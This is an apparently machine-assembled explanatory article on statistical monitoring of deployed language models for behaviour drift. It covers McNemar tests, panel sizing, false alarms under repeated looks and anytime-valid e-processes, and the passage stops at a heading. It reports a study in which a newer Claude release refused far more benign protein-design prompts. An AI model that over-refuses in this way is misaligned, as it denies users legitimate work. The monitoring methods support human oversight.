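# Monitoring AI Models for Behaviour Drift under Repeated Looks: McNemar Tests, E-Processes and False-Alarm Control

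## What is behaviour drift, and how does a fixed set of prompts record it?

Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a deployed language model responds to the same input. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on their own machines and sell access through an API. A customer's program sends the API a model name and some text and gets text back, but the customer cannot see what happens in between. If an assistant that answered questions about drug dosages in March begins to refuse them in April, the code that calls it will look the same as before, and the people responsible for that code may first hear of the change from their users.

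The usual way to detect drift is to give the model the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies. Language models often answer the same prompt differently even when nothing about them has changed, so some of the differences are noise, and with daily comparisons that noise will eventually look like a real change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the problem as one of statistical process control, the discipline factories use to monitor production lines. The aim is to determine whether the system's behaviour has changed, rather than whether a given answer is good.

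### What can change behind an unchanged name

The most obvious possible cause of drift is a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the output. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update models under unchanged names, and that an update aimed at one task can alter behaviour on others. Some general names are meant to point to newer models over time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reviews the public documents of five providers and one hosting company and finds that four of the six use such names. For instance, Google's changelog for 8 October 2026 records that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, though nothing in the model's reply shows the switch.

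Customers who want stability can use a pinned name, which refers to one fixed version. But even the firmest promise that Facchini found, Anthropic's, doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. One person coded these documents with a language model's help, and no second reader checked the classification. Filters are separate programs that screen requests or replies, so a new one can raise the refusal rate without any change to the weights. For example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

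The system prompt, the hidden text that precedes the user's message, can also change a model's answers. In many open models it includes today's date, which the software fills in automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) varied only that date, within 2024 to 2026, for six open models on four benchmarks. A median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong from one date to another, and moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%.

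Serving software can also change a model's answers, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size slightly alters rounding. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels, and that the estimate fell to roughly 0.16% after a manual review removed scoring errors. Zahran and colleagues saw changes on 4.2% of questions when they changed the batch size. The size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the model and the task. The gap doesn't seem to arise because refusals are steadier than right-or-wrong answers, since the batching study's capability labels changed even less (0.14%) than its safety labels. According to Facchini, OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the same model's output.

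Products that look things up before answering have another component that can change, the search index. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) argues that rebuilding it can amount to a new release even when the weights and the API stay the same.

From outside, all of these causes look alike. What a customer can observe is a change in what the name returns.

### Panels, snapshots and flips

A panel is a fixed set of prompts given repeatedly to one model. A snapshot is the record of the model's responses to the panel on one date, with each response labelled as refused or answered, or as right or wrong if the question has a known solution. Everything else must also stay fixed between snapshots, including the wording, the settings and the labelling rule. The rule may or may not count a hedged half-answer as a refusal, but it must treat such replies the same way in every snapshot.

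The choice of prompts limits what changes a panel can detect. Xu and Wu (2026) note in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that a prompt carries no information about change if every version of a model always answers it correctly, or never does. They screened eleven benchmarks for questions on which recent GPT models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and rejected several famous benchmarks. The prompts' subject matter also affects what the panel detects. When Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), the overall score on a preliminary battery covering seven kinds of misalignment did not move, although two of the seven kinds shifted clearly. Kaplan's 180 prompts consist of 30 questions in six wordings each. Replies to different wordings of the same question tend to move together, so the unit of statistical analysis is the question rather than the prompt.

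Take an invented panel of 400 distinct prompts. In the first snapshot the model refuses 120 of them, and in the second it refuses 134. Because the prompts are the same both times, each one falls into one of four cells:

| | Refused in second snapshot | Answered in second snapshot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in first snapshot | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Answered in first snapshot | 24 | 256 | 280 |
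| Total | 134 | 266 | 400 |

A flip is a prompt whose label differs between the two snapshots. Here 24 prompts went from answered to refused and 10 went from refused to answered, for a total of 34 flips. The net change is the number of flips in one direction minus the number in the other, as a share of the panel. Here it is (24 − 10)/400, or 3.5 percentage points, which is also the rise in the refusal rate from 30% to 33.5%. Churn is the share of the panel that flipped in either direction, which is (24 + 10)/400, or 8.5%.

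The two refusal rates alone do not determine the churn. Totals of 120 and 134 refusals are compatible with anything from 14 flips to 254, and only a prompt-by-prompt record settles where in that range the truth lies. A second invented table makes the same point with 30 flips each way:

| | Refused in second snapshot | Answered in second snapshot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in first snapshot | 90 | 30 | 120 |
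| Answered in first snapshot | 30 | 250 | 280 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The refusal rate is 30% on both dates, so the net change is zero. Churn is 60/400, or 15%. Someone who followed only the refusal rate would miss that the result changed on 60 prompts.

Cancellation of this kind is common in real data. Xu and Wu gave 300 instruction-following prompts to GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. The average score fell by 2.0 points, but the new model did reliably better on 10.7% of the prompts and reliably worse on 13.3%, with "reliably" meaning a statistically significant shift of at least 20 points in a prompt's own success rate. This is not evidence of silent drift, because the upgrade had a new name that customers could see, but it shows how little an average can reveal about individual answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports the same effect without a change of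 model. For SmolLM3, a small open model, changing the date flipped on average 20.5% of a set of coding problems, while the score moved by 3.5 points.

### The vocabulary of testing

Are 24 flips towards refusal and 10 away from it enough to conclude that the model has become more inclined to refuse? Answering this requires a few statistical terms, which a coin example can introduce.

A null hypothesis is the claim that nothing is going on, which researchers test against the data. If someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads, the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. In monitoring, it is some version of "the model has not changed". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares a model's refusals of the same prompts under two different cues, and its null hypothesis is that the probability of refusal is the same under both. A simple refusal monitor compares two dates instead,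 so its null hypothesis is that the probability of refusal is the same on both dates.

The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin land on the same side at least nine times with probability 22/1024, or about 0.02. A small p-value means that the null hypothesis fits the data badly, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 in a comparison of two snapshots does not mean there is a 2% chance that the model is unchanged, because that chance also depends on how often models change.

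A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. A false alarm is one raised when the model has not changed, and under this rule a single comparison of an unchanged model produces one at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a real change of a given size. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, ten tosses bring the p-value below 0.05 in only 38% of attempts, while forty tosses do so in about 98%. The lack of an alarm from a small panel is therefore weak evidence of stability, and Kaplan argues that any report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed.

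A look is an occasion when someone tests the accumulated data and could raise an alarm. Looks and snapshots need not coincide, since a team might collect a snapshot every night but test only once a month. The 5% in the rule above applies to a single look.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in its March 2023 version and 5% in its June version. These were separately dated releases, so the result describes a difference between two versions. A commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability, a distinction that applies to any fixed set of prompts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between tests run through the same interface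 in mid-August and early October.

Facchini's audit comes closer to a controlled test of a pinned name. It simulates a venture-capital screening in which the model receives a short pitch for a language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university, and returns a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros. The pitch stays the same, but the founder's details vary. The names signal gender and one of six origins, and the university is either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Facchini sent each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls. The model was gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a pinned OpenAI version. The audit ran on 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026, with prompt files that match byte for byte.

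The model chose to invest in every case, so the comparison rests on the amounts. Facchini estimated nine effects of the founder's profile on the amount and found that, taken together, they differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The estimated premium for an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. However, none of the nine changes is individually significant after correcting for nine tests, when the analysis treats the 36 founder names rather than the thousands of calls as the independent units. The evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but does not establish that any particular bias grew or shrank.

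Facchini then ran the same prompts a third time, on 18 October 2026, and found no detectable change from five weeks earlier; the elite premium was 0.38. This replicate helps distinguish the one-year change from ordinary variation between runs. For four of the nine effects, including the elite and French premiums, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three others, including the premium for female founders, it was less than twice as large, so ordinary variation could explain it. These ratios rest on only one replicate, which Facchini acknowledges is not enough to establish the normal variation between runs.

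The 2025 run also did not log which model the server reported using, so the model is identified only by the code that made the calls. The input may have differed between the two runs even though the prompt files were identical. Zahran and colleagues note that customers can neither control nor log a date that the provider inserts on its own servers. If OpenAI adds one to requests for this model, the runs differed in at least that respect. The audit's outcome is a sum of money averaged over many calls, so there are no refusals or flips to count.

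### Rate, answers and date

The audit also doesn't show when the pattern changed, which could have been on any one day or gradually over the twelve months. In a panel of refusals, individual answers can change even if the overall refusal rate doesn't. Monitoring methods therefore address three questions, each with its own null hypothesis: whether the overall rate changed, whether individual answers changed, and when the change happened.

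McNemar's test is the standard tool for checking whether the refusal rate moved in a single planned comparison. It uses only the prompts that flipped, and its null hypothesis is that flips towards refusal are as likely as flips away from it. In the first table, the relevant counts are 24 flips in one direction and 10 in the other. In the second table, the counts are 30 and 30, so there is no evidence that the rate moved.

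An unchanged model flips some labels by chance, so a test of whether individual answers changed cannot use zero flips as its null hypothesis. Chen and colleagues ran the same opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5 and found that the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. The share of labels that a model normally flips when asked twice is its noise floor, and a churn figure means little without it. Churn of 15% would be striking if the noise floor were 3%, but unremarkable if it were 14%.

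Two snapshots can only place a change somewhere between them. Dating it more precisely takes a series of snapshots and a rule for raising an alarm that uses only the data collected so far. Xie describes such a rule as a threshold on a running statistic, where a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before a real change is detected. Monthly runs of Facchini's audit might have narrowed the date of the change to a few weeks, but testing after each run would have created twelve chances for a false alarm instead of the original design's one.

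## What does McNemar's test show when two snapshots are compared once?

The first invented panel had 24 flips towards refusal and 10 away from it. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the refusal rate had not changed.

### Why flips behave like coin tosses

Suppose the model refuses a certain prompt with probability p on both dates. The chance of an answer followed by a refusal is (1 − p)p, the same as the chance of a refusal followed by an answer, so a flip on that prompt is equally likely to go either way. This holds even if every prompt has a different p, so nobody has to estimate these probabilities. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Instability Floors*, a study of clinical AI agents, and conclude that the test needs only one response per prompt on each date.

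If the model has not changed, the 34 flips resemble 34 tosses of a fair coin. Let b be the number of flips towards refusal and c the number away from it. The number of heads in b + c tosses averages (b + c)/2, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. So b lies (b − c)/√(b + c) standard deviations from its average, and squaring this gives the statistic that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

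In the example, the statistic equals (24 − 10)²/34, or 5.76. If there are many flips and the refusal rate hasn't changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. It then exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and is 5.76 or more about 1.6% of the time.

The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of approximating them. A fair coin lands heads at least 24 times in 34 tosses with probability 0.012. Doubling this to allow for equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.024. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.017. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it.

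| Version | p-value for 24 flips against 10 | p-value for 5 flips against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Exact binomial | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| Mid-p | 0.017 | 0.031 |

All four versions raise an alarm at the 5% level for the running example, but they give different results for five flips in the same direction. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so a team that raised an alarm on that result would have a false-alarm rate above 5%. The exact test avoids this because it needs at least six flips to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

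The exact test loses some power because flips come in whole numbers, so its real false-alarm rate is often well below the nominal 5%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an unchanged agent, the exact test raised an alarm in 0.4% of runs with 50 cases and 2.9% of runs with 300.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the versions of McNemar's test on simulated panels of 500 prompts. Every version's false-alarm rate was within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the simulated change was large enough that theory predicted 80% power, the chi-squared and mid-p versions typically reached 79%, and the exact and continuity-corrected versions 76%.

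The exact test seems best when flips are few or false alarms would cause serious problems. Mid-p suits a team that wants more power and can accept a false-alarm rate that sometimes goes slightly above 5%. The chi-squared version is adequate once there are several dozen flips, and it is simple enough to compute by hand.

Near the significance threshold, the choice between the chi-squared and exact versions of McNemar's test can decide whether a difference counts as significant. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differ by 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 sentence-completion questions. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. Kotawala reports p = 0.049 from the chi-squared version and p = 0.054 from the exact one. A team that picks the version after seeing both p-values has two chances at an alarm, so the plan should fix the version in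 advance. It should also fix the date of the comparison, because repeated looks inflate the false-alarm rate.

### How many prompts a panel needs

A team can work out the size of its panel before collecting any data. It has to choose δ, the smallest net change worth detecting, along with a false-alarm rate α and a power 1 − β. The required number of prompts is

N* = (z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ²

The two z terms are points on the normal distribution, 1.96 for a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. σ² is the variance of a single prompt's change, scored as +1 for a flip towards refusal, −1 for a flip away from it and 0 for no flip. It equals the churn minus the square of the net change.

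The running example has a churn of 0.085 and a net change of 0.035, so σ² is 0.0838. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0838/0.001225, or about 537 prompts. The panel had only 400, enough to detect a true 3.5-point rise in the refusal rate about 68% of the time. The result is still significant, but a team that wanted to detect such changes reliably would have needed a larger panel.

Kotawala tested the formula on three pairs of real models by drawing 1,000 random samples of N* questions for each pair. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

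Using the same prompts on both dates greatly reduces the number needed. If the team had used 400 fresh prompts for the second snapshot and found the same two refusal rates, the variance would be the sum of the two rates' variances, 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.335 × 0.665, or 0.433. The p-value would be about 0.29, and the team would need about 2,770 prompts in each snapshot instead of 537. Most of the variation in refusals comes from differences between prompts, and it cancels when the prompts are the same.

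In Kotawala's 40 comparisons of open models, pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factor is roughly 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. Two snapshots of one model probably agree more than two different models do, so pairing may reduce the number of questions more in monitoring than on leaderboards.

The difference between two snapshots carries the variance of both, so the calculation of how many prompts are needed has to include both. It is easy to start instead from a formula that counts the variance of only one snapshot and multiply the result by (1 − ρ) to account for pairing, which gives about half the correct number. In an example from Kotawala, this mistake gives 515 prompts instead of the 1,028 needed.

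Churn also makes a given net change harder to detect, so a noisier model needs a larger panel. If 37 prompts in the running example had flipped towards refusal and 23 away, the refusal rate would still have risen by 3.5 points, but the statistic would have fallen to 3.27 (p = 0.07) and the required panel would have grown to about 950 prompts.

### Leaderboard gaps and similar questions

Kotawala applied the formula to public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on shared questions. He calls a gap between two models unresolved if the benchmark has fewer than N* questions for a gap of that size. Across five open models and four benchmarks, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten open models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models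 were unresolved.

A difference between two models can be statistically significant and still count as unresolved under Kotawala's criterion. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, while the criterion requires 2.80. For example, the models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro differ with p below 0.01, but the formula requires 13,086 questions to resolve them, slightly more than the benchmark contains. The criterion is a standard for designing benchmarks and doesn't overturn a significant result.

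All these figures assume that the questions are independent. That assumption is harmless for an unchanged model that samples each reply separately, because each answer then flips independently of the others, even if the prompts are alike. It fails when something unrelated to a model update, such as the date in the system prompt, shifts the answers to similar prompts in the same direction. It also fails when a team wants to generalise from the panel to everything its users might ask. In both cases, four wordings of one question provide less evidence than four different questions.

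The usual correction for clustered prompts multiplies the required sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ICC is the intra-cluster correlation, a measure of how similar results are within a cluster. If the 400 prompts in the running example were 100 questions in four wordings each, with an ICC of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6. The required panel would grow from 537 prompts to about 860, and dividing the test statistic by 1.6 would raise the p-value from 0.016 to about 0.058. A simple alternative is to give each question one label, by majority vote over its wordings, before counting flips.

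Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. MMLU-Pro divides its questions into 14 subjects of about 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, Kotawala estimated an ICC of only 0.036, but that raised the required number of questions from 433 to 13,621. Treating subjects as clusters increased the number of unresolved neighbouring pairs from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

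The exact count depends on how one defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in two gave 5 of 9, and grouping questions by difficulty gave 9 of 9. Random groups, which should have no effect, brought the count back to 4.

### Testing compressed models for lost accuracy

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test on a problem close to drift detection. Companies store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, and they need to know whether this has made the model less accurate. The team ran several open models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, first at standard 16-bit precision and then in modified versions. They counted a question as a loss if only the original model answered it correctly, and as a gain if only the modified version did.

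Their test is exact and one-sided, so only an excess of losses can raise an alarm. A one-sided test halves the p-value for a given loss and is suitable when improvements aren't a concern. A refusal monitor usually needs the two-sided version, because both more and fewer refusals can cause problems.

In theory, four of the modifications should have changed nothing. The team reran the same command, switched to different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the labels flipped anyway, but the flips were balanced between the two directions and no p-value fell below 0.5.

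Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B show what the test adds to a count of flips. One was an 8-bit version of the model. The other kept the original weights and used 8-bit numbers only for attention, which relates each word to earlier ones, and for the attention cache.

| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Losses | Gains | Churn | Drop in accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | none | 0.60 |
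| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |

An alarm set to go off at 5% churn would have flagged both versions, but only one of them had become less accurate.

The paper's most quoted result is that the method can detect a drop of 0.3 points. This result comes from the 70B version of Llama with 8-bit attention, which had 453 losses and 395 gains on 20,282 questions (one-sided p = 0.025). The evidence is weaker than it is for the 8B model, and a two-sided test would have given p = 0.050, right on the threshold.

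Kübler and colleagues also used three tests to detect a loss. One pooled all the questions, one used the benchmark with the most significant drop, and one combined the p-values of the separate benchmarks with Fisher's method. They counted a loss as detected if any of the three tests gave a p-value below 0.05. Each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, so the combined rule is only guaranteed a rate of at most 15%, although the true rate in their simulations was usually lower.

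The same rule also flags a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, whose accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. The pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), and the alarm came from the other two tests. The most lopsided benchmark had 17 losses and 4 gains. That could be real damage to one skill or a false alarm allowed by the looser guarantee, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

A drop of 0.3 points is not easy to detect, even with 25,282 questions. The paper's formula for the power of the one-sided test is 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/churn)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, the test has a 77% chance of detecting the drop if 4% of labels flip, and a 48% chance if 9% do.

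Kübler and colleagues also show that prompts that never flip add computation without adding statistical power. They ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and proposed dropping the 5,604 questions whose label never changed. They report that 6,807 questions remained, but these two counts add up to more than the total of 12,032, so the exact saving is unclear. The trimmed set kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that 8-bit attention had caused.

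### Three releases of Claude Opus

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to compare successive releases of one model line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Their benchmark, *RefusalBench*, has 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set describe the same task but differ in the target protein's biological risk, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (open to both harmful and legitimate use). The team gave each prompt five times to each release.

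With three snapshots there are three possible pairwise comparisons. Cochran's Q is an extension of McNemar's test that first checks whether the refusal rate differs among any of them. For k snapshots,

Q = (k − 1) [k ΣGⱼ² − (ΣGⱼ)²] / [k ΣLᵢ − ΣLᵢ²]

Here Gⱼ is the number of refusals in snapshot j, and Lᵢ is the number of snapshots in which the model refused prompt i. A prompt that the model always refused or always answered adds nothing to the denominator, just as it adds nothing to McNemar's test. If the refusal rate is constant, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For two snapshots the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

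Weidener and colleagues matched the responses by prompt and trial number, which gave 703 sets of three, and obtained Q = 212.43, where anything above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. They then compared the versions in pairs. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three responses flipped towards refusal and three flipped away from it. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 flipped towards refusal and one flipped away.

These tests treat five responses to the same prompt as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The team also reports results with one label per prompt, set by majority vote over the five trials. By this measure, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did not differ on any prompt, while 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. An exact test on 23 changes in one direction and none in the other gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, so the conclusion still holds.

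Of the 23 new refusals, 21 concerned benign proteins, and the refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33% to 77%. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt. The releases had different names, so this was not silent drift, but the same pattern would appear in a panel if a provider made such a change without renaming the model.

The result also suggests a limit to trimming a panel. The 112 flips average almost five per prompt across the 23 prompts, so Opus 4.6 probably answered these prompts nearly every time and Opus 4.7 nearly always refused them. A team that had kept only the prompts with unsteady labels under Opus 4.6 would have dropped most of these 23. Trimming works for compression because small numerical errors mostly change answers that were already uncertain. A refusal panel should keep some stable prompts because a new refusal policy can flip those too.

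### Flips that cancel

The second invented panel has 30 flips each way, so McNemar's statistic is zero and the p-value is 1. An update that made a model stricter about medical questions and more relaxed about legal ones could produce this table.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how badly the test handles such cases by simulating a clinical agent that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move a patient to intensive care. They took the probabilities from repeated runs of a real model. In one scenario, nothing changed between the two conditions. In another, the probability of a yes rose by up to 10 percentage points in every case. In a third, it rose in half the cases and fell by as much in the other half. They ran each scenario 2,000 times, and the results for 300 cases were as follows.

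| Scenario | Average churn | Runs in which the exact test raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| All cases shift the same way | 12.2% | 94.4% |
| Half shift up, half shift down | 11.7% | 5.2% |

The last two scenarios have almost the same churn, but the test almost always detects one and almost always misses the other. A larger panel would not help in the missed scenario, because its net change is zero.

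If a team can guess where the opposing changes lie, it can test medical and legal prompts separately, though this means running more tests. Otherwise it has to compare the churn with the noise floor. Kübler and colleagues object that churn offers no principled null hypothesis, since harmless numerical errors also flip labels. Their objection is fair for a fixed threshold such as 5%, but not for a noise floor measured on the team's own model.

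### When the test finds nothing

McNemar's test can easily miss a real change when the panel is small. In the same simulations, with 50 cases instead of 300, the test detected the uniform shift in only 14.6% of runs. The shift was also present in the other 85%, so a team that read those results as evidence of stability would have been wrong.

A confidence interval for the net change is more informative. Its approximate 95% limits are the observed net change plus or minus 1.96 × σ/√N. For the panel with 30 flips each way, that is 0 ± 3.8 points, which is compatible with no change in the refusal rate but also with a rise or fall of 3 points. Solving the sample-size formula for the net change shows that, at this level of churn, a panel of 400 has 80% power only for net changes of about 5.4 points or more.

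To claim stability, a team has to decide beforehand how large a change it could tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin. This panel would support a claim that the refusal rate was stable with a margin of 5 points, but not with a margin of 2. At the same churn, the team would need over 1,400 prompts to bring the interval within the 2-point margin, even if the observed net change was again zero.

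## How much do repeated looks inflate false alarms, and what do planned looks repair?

McNemar's test has a 5% false-alarm rate only for a single planned look, but a team that wants to detect a change quickly will check every week or every night. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, and how fast it rises depends on whether each check uses only new data or all the data collected so far.

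### New data each week, or one growing dataset

Suppose a team runs its panel on an unchanged model every Monday and Friday and compares the two snapshots. Each weekly test uses fresh responses, so the tests are independent. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the team should expect two or three false alarms a year. At the 2.9% rate that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for the exact test with 300 cases, the yearly chance would still be 78%.

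The team could bring the yearly chance of a false alarm down to 5% by using a threshold of about 0.001 for each weekly test. But the panel in the running example would then need about 1,170 prompts instead of 537 to keep 80% power to detect a 3.5-point rise in the refusal rate.

Many teams would instead compare every weekly snapshot with the same January snapshot. All 52 tests then share January's noise, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly 63%.

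Repeated looks are more strongly correlated when the team adds each week's flips to a running tally and tests the whole tally. Test statistics computed from the first n₁ and the first n₂ observations have a correlation of √(n₁/n₂), which is 0.71 for the first two weeks but 0.99 for weeks 51 and 52. A late look uses mostly the same data as the one before it, so it adds little false-alarm risk.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated the effect for normally distributed data, with looks at equal intervals and a two-sided 5% test at each:

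| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |

Fifty looks at one growing dataset therefore raise the chance of a false alarm much less than fifty independent tests do. However, that chance keeps rising towards 100% as the looks continue. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of the test statistic grow in proportion to √(2 ln ln n) as the number of observations n increases. This growth is extremely slow but has no upper limit, so the statistic will eventually cross 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

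A recent simulation closely matches the old figures. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect, and tested the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000. By the tenth look, 19.5% of the trials had produced a false alarm, and by the hundredth, 37.6%. A single test at the end produced false alarms in 5.1% of trials.

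Repeated looks inflate false alarms even in tests for a change in only one direction. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems and stopped each one as soon as an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. With one planned look, this happens by chance 2.5% of the time. With a look after every batch of data, it happened in 16.38% of 10,000 simulations.

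### Six tied models and 200 looks

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, evaluated McNemar's test itself under repeated looks. They simulated six models, each about 60% accurate, answering the same 2,000 questions, and checked the results after every ten questions, for 200 looks in total. At each look they tested all 30 claims of the form "model A is better than model B", using Holm's correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for the number of claims. They counted a run as wrong if any look produced a false claim.

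With a single planned look, 3.3% of runs gave a false alarm using the exact McNemar test and 3.6% using a paired z-test, which divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. Both rates are below the intended 5%. The table gives the results for 200 looks, including two other scenarios in which some of the models really did differ. The last column is for Khosravi and Huo's anytime-valid test, which uses e-processes, running statistics that can be checked at any time.

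| Simulated models | Exact McNemar test | Paired z-test | Anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs, other models different | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No exact ties, but some gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

These error rates are for 30 claims together, so a team that repeats one McNemar test should not expect exactly 30%. The comparison between one look and 200 is still fair because both used the same correction for the number of claims.

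The z-test probably did worse than McNemar's test because of the earliest looks. After ten questions, Holm's correction requires a p-value below about 0.0017 for the first claim. The z-test gives one if model A alone is right on five questions and model B alone on none, because the estimated standard error is unreliable with so little data. McNemar's exact test gives 0.031 for the same result, and would raise an alarm at that look only if model A alone were right on all ten questions.

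Repeated looks led to far fewer false claims on a real leaderboard. Khosravi and Huo also took the 20 highest-scoring of 395 open models and revealed the questions of six benchmarks in 50 random orders. The ordinary methods made a false claim in at most 4% of the orders, excluding one benchmark whose partial-credit scores make McNemar's test unsuitable. Different models are seldom exactly tied, so there are few chances to make a false claim. This offers little reassurance for drift monitoring, because an unchanged model is exactly tied with itself, as in the first row of the table.

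### What the protection costs in power

An anytime-valid test has to guard against an error at every possible look, so it needs stronger evidence at any one look. Khosravi and Huo measured the effect by comparing their test, which they checked 200 times, with ordinary tests run once at the end. With two tied pairs, there were 13 real differences among the six models. After 2,000 questions, the ordinary tests found an average of 12.98 of them and the anytime-valid test found 12.79. With near ties, there were 15 real differences, and the ordinary tests found an average of 11.97 and the anytime-valid test 11.62.

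On the real leaderboard, after a quarter of a benchmark, the ordinary tests found up to 8 percentage points more of the true differences than the anytime-valid test did. By halfway, the anytime-valid test matched or passed the strongest ordinary method on five of the six benchmarks and trailed by 4 points on the other. Part of this recovery comes from taking account of how many questions remain, which an open-ended monitor cannot do. Near the end of a benchmark, the remaining questions can no longer reverse a lead.

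Patra and Jha found a much larger loss of power. When they gave the reading app a small but real effect, their e-process had detected it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a single test planned for that sample size would have had 52% power. At 400 pupils per group, the figures were 48% and 81%, and by 1,000 the e-process had detected the effect in 92% of trials.

The two studies are compatible. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation, most of the differences were large enough for any method to detect with 2,000 questions, so the choice of method had little effect on power. The loss of power is greatest when the sample is only just big enough for a single planned test, which is probably usually the case for a team that sized its panel with the formula for N*.

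The same guarantee allows an evaluation to stop early. Khosravi and Huo stopped testing each of the 395 models once it was certain whether that model was in the top three. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions, this settled every model's status with 6.2% of the computation needed for a full evaluation.

### Thresholds for four planned looks

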